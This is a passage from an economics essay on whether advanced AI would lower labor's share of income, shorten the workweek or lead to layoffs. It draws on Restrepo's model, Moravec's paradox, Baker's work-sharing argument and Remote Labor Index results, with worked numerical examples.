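5. Workers earn the value of the compute they save, *A* × *H* in total. That amount levels off while *Q* keeps growing, so labor's share of income, *H* / (*Q* + *H*), falls toward zero.

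Pay does not fall to zero in this model, because compute is never free. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, provided compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they could produce what they did before. A competitive economy would employ them outside the zone only if their work were worth at least that much there.

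A cook could still have a job in Restrepo's future, since hospitality may be supplementary, but the cook's pay could not exceed the cost of a machine that did the job equally well. Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" would change this. He asks whether a patient would really insist on a human therapist if an AI one were as good as the best humans, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He argues that enough compute can make up for whatever the machine lacks.

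Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that this can't be right for everything. People watch athletes partly because they struggle, and compute can't supply human struggle. They also point to goods whose value depends on rank, which the model leaves out, and to people who work because it fulfills them. Altman's "relative game" would matter here because, if AI makes most goods cheap, people may compete for the few things it can't make more of, such as a table at a famous chef's restaurant, and bid up the pay of the people who provide them.

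Thompson and colleagues are less sure than Restrepo that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers start from an economy that is already partly automated. The owners of AI could also gain so much political power that workers would not receive what their work is worth.

### A model in which people stay scarce

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a different result, that labor can keep a positive share of income even if compute grows without limit. It changes one assumption by giving physical and cognitive tasks different automation costs. The change is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier for computers than many physical skills that people take for granted.

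Suppose AI does all the thinking, but people still have to lay pipes and lift patients. More output then requires more of both kinds of work. Because computing power keeps growing while the number of workers does not, physical work becomes relatively scarce. Wages for that work rise, and the people who do it keep receiving part of every increase in output.

The table compares the two cases with invented numbers. Compute (*Q*) grows 100-fold, from 100 units to 10,000, while the amount of human work stays the same. In the first case, output is *Q* + 100. In the second, it is 2 × √(*Q* × 100), so production requires both machines and people.

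| | Output | Wages | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| After, if machines can do all bottleneck work | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |
| After, if some of it still needs people | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The economy grows much less in the second case, but workers earn ten times as much as before.

The answer depends on how long physical work stays hard to automate. Restrepo's model allows for machines that do physical work at a high cost. If that cost is finite and compute grows without limit, automating the work eventually becomes worthwhile, and the first case applies again. Gates expects robots to start competing with people in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. If he is right, physical bottlenecks may protect wages only for a while.

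Neither model predicts the workweek, because neither lets people choose how long to work. But they suggest different reasons it might change. If human labor stays scarce, hourly pay rises tenfold, and hours respond to pay as they have historically, a 40-hour week would fall to between 25 and 32 hours. The week would be shorter, but Altman would still be right that it won't fall to four hours.

If machines can do everything, hourly pay levels off, and owning a share in the machines matters much more. Someone who earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week and has no other income would lose 20% of their income by moving to 32 hours at the same hourly rate. If they also received $3,000 a week from a share in the machines, they would lose only 5%. People with a large share would probably work much less, while people with none would face the same choice as today.

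### Will firms cut jobs or hours?

Total hours of paid work can fall because each person works fewer hours or because fewer people have jobs, and only the first shortens the workweek. A firm with 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week uses 4,000 hours of work a week. If AI cuts that by 20%, 3,200 hours remain. The firm can keep all 100 people at 32 hours, or lay off 20 and keep the other 80 at 40 hours.

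The economist Alex Tabarrok made the same point about the whole economy in April 2026. A 40% unemployment rate and a three-day week involve the same number of working hours, though the first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful. Tabarrok is fairly optimistic because Americans' annual hours have fallen by about 40% since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). But that decline took some 150 years, and an employer that loses a fifth of its work in two years has much less time to shorten the week gradually.

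Costs often push an employer toward layoffs. In the table, each employee earns $25 an hour and costs the employer another $200 a week in health insurance and other expenses that don't depend on hours worked.

| | Weekly cost today | If overtime pay began at 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80 people at 40 hours | $96,000 | $104,000 |
| 100 people at 32 hours, same hourly pay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 people at 32 hours, same weekly pay | $120,000 | $120,000 |

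A four-day week at full pay would cost the firm the same $120,000 it spent before AI. But layoffs would save it $24,000 a week, and a competitor that makes them can cut its prices. Gates describes this kind of spiral, in which one company uses AI to lower prices, its rivals have to follow, and start-ups replace any that refuse. He adds that taxes encourage it, because employers pay payroll tax on workers but can usually deduct the cost of a robot at once.

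The law can change which option is cheaper. If overtime pay began at 32 hours, layoffs would cost more than a shorter week with the same hourly pay, though still less than one with the same weekly pay. The Sanders bill would go further because it protects weekly pay. Under that bill, employing the 80 people for 40 hours would cost $126,000, more than the four-day week at full pay. In his article about Republicans and AI, Baker complains that the federal government has recently encouraged longer weeks instead, by exempting the overtime premium from income tax.

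Employers also have their own reasons to keep people. Layoffs mean paying severance, losing knowledge and frightening the remaining staff, and the firm may have to hire again if the AI works less well than expected or business improves. The choice also depends on how the automated tasks are spread across jobs. A shorter week is fairly easy to arrange if AI takes over a fifth of everyone's tasks, because no particular person is redundant. But if it takes over the whole job of 20 call-center workers, shortening the week would mean retraining them to do part of their colleagues' work.

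Many firms will prefer to cut neither jobs nor hours. If our example firm could sell 25% more, it would need all 4,000 hours again. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Fortune that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, "but now I can get 20 hours of work". Tim Walsh, who runs the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, expects to employ more people because AI lets the firm take on more business. This is close to what Altman expects, except that the employer decides to do more. This outcome depends on customers wanting the extra output and on people still being the cheapest way to supply part of it.

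### Baker's case for sharing the work

In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, Baker (2026) responds to Gates, who told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI would take people's jobs. Baker argues that even a huge rise in productivity need not cause mass unemployment, because working hours are not fixed and everyone could work less if there were less work to do.

In the example in Baker's post, 150 million American workers average 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total, and AI raises productivity by a third over ten years. Baker calculates that the country could then produce the same output in 180 billion hours, or 1,200 hours per worker.

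That sum is wrong. Workers who produce a third more per hour need three-quarters of the time for the same output, not two-thirds, so the total would be about 202 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker. To cut it to 180 billion, productivity would have to rise by half. The correction makes the example weaker but still useful. Germans now work about 1,350 hours a year, and an American could reach that total by working 30 hours a week for 45 weeks and taking seven weeks off.

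A more serious problem is that Baker's example turns the whole gain into free time. American workers would produce no more in 2036 than in 2026 and, on average, would have no more to spend. In the long-run data, people took only about a fifth of productivity gains as time off. At that rate, a one-third rise in productivity would reduce the working year to about 1,700 hours. Baker blames the long American work year on business interests and the politicians they fund, whereas Altman blames people's endless wants. They could both be partly right, and Baker's argument would hold even if people didn't want a 1,350-hour year, as long as a law or a bargain spread the work when the alternative was layoffs.

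A rise of a third in ten years is also small compared with what Altman means by superintelligence. It equals 2.9% a year, against the 2.4% that Baker gives for the United States from 1947 to 1973. If AI instead removed 90% of all work and nothing new replaced it, sharing out the rest would give everyone Altman's four-hour week. Past technology never came near that because people kept finding new work that only people could do, but far more capable AI might do the new work as well.

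### How fast is AI improving?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

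That is very fast progress for 13 months, but it does not mean that freelancers now need 41% fewer hours, because someone still has to check which projects the AI got right. Suppose 100 projects would each take a person ten hours, for a total of 1,000. AI does 41 of them well, and people redo the other 59. If checking takes one hour per project, the whole job takes 690 hours, a saving of 31%. If checking takes four hours per project, it takes 990, a saving of only 1%. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely and hand over as a finished project, so it leaves out the work of nurses and cashiers and most of what managers do.

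Cost matters as well as ability. In an analysis cited by Thompson and colleagues, people would remain cheaper for decades at tasks that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That can be true only of very small tasks, because 20 years of halving cuts a cost about a millionfold. But many workplaces have plenty of tasks too small to justify building a special system, such as one that takes a baker two minutes a day.

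Even a real saving of 31% might not go to the freelancers as free time. Clients might order more projects at lower prices, or a third of the freelancers might lose their income while the rest worked as long as before. So far, workers have mostly filled the time AI saves them with other work.

### Busy without a job

Altman's prediction that people will be busy could come true even if hardly anyone had a paid job, since many retired people are busy too. The philosopher Stephen Cave, whom Lichtenberg quotes, calls it a "presentist fallacy" to treat today's jobs as the best standard for meaningful activity, since most of those jobs have existed for only a few decades.

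The usual measure of the workweek, average hours per employed person, would be misleading in such a world. If nine out of ten workers lost their jobs and the tenth still worked 40 hours a week, the average would be 40, and Altman could say that AI had not shortened the workweek. Averaged over everyone who used to work, it would be four hours, the figure he ruled out.

Restrepo worries that people would lose the recognition that work has given them, and the sense that others depend on them. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Restrepo means that the economy would not depend on their work. A father who cooks for his children would still be missed at dinner, and so would the only goalkeeper in a village team. Altman's claim that people want to be useful to each other may therefore hold up better under superintelligence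 than his forecast about paid work. It is less clear how many people would spend their time being useful to others. Dambisa Moyo, an economist in Britain's House of Lords, told Fortune that many countries already have a lot of young men who are doing nothing. In the guaranteed-income experiment that Altman helped fund, people spent most of their extra time on leisure.

People doing unpaid work would also need an income. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Altman proposed something similar in his 2021 essay. On the podcast he predicted how people would spend their days after superintelligence, but in the published quotations he does not explain what most of them would live on.
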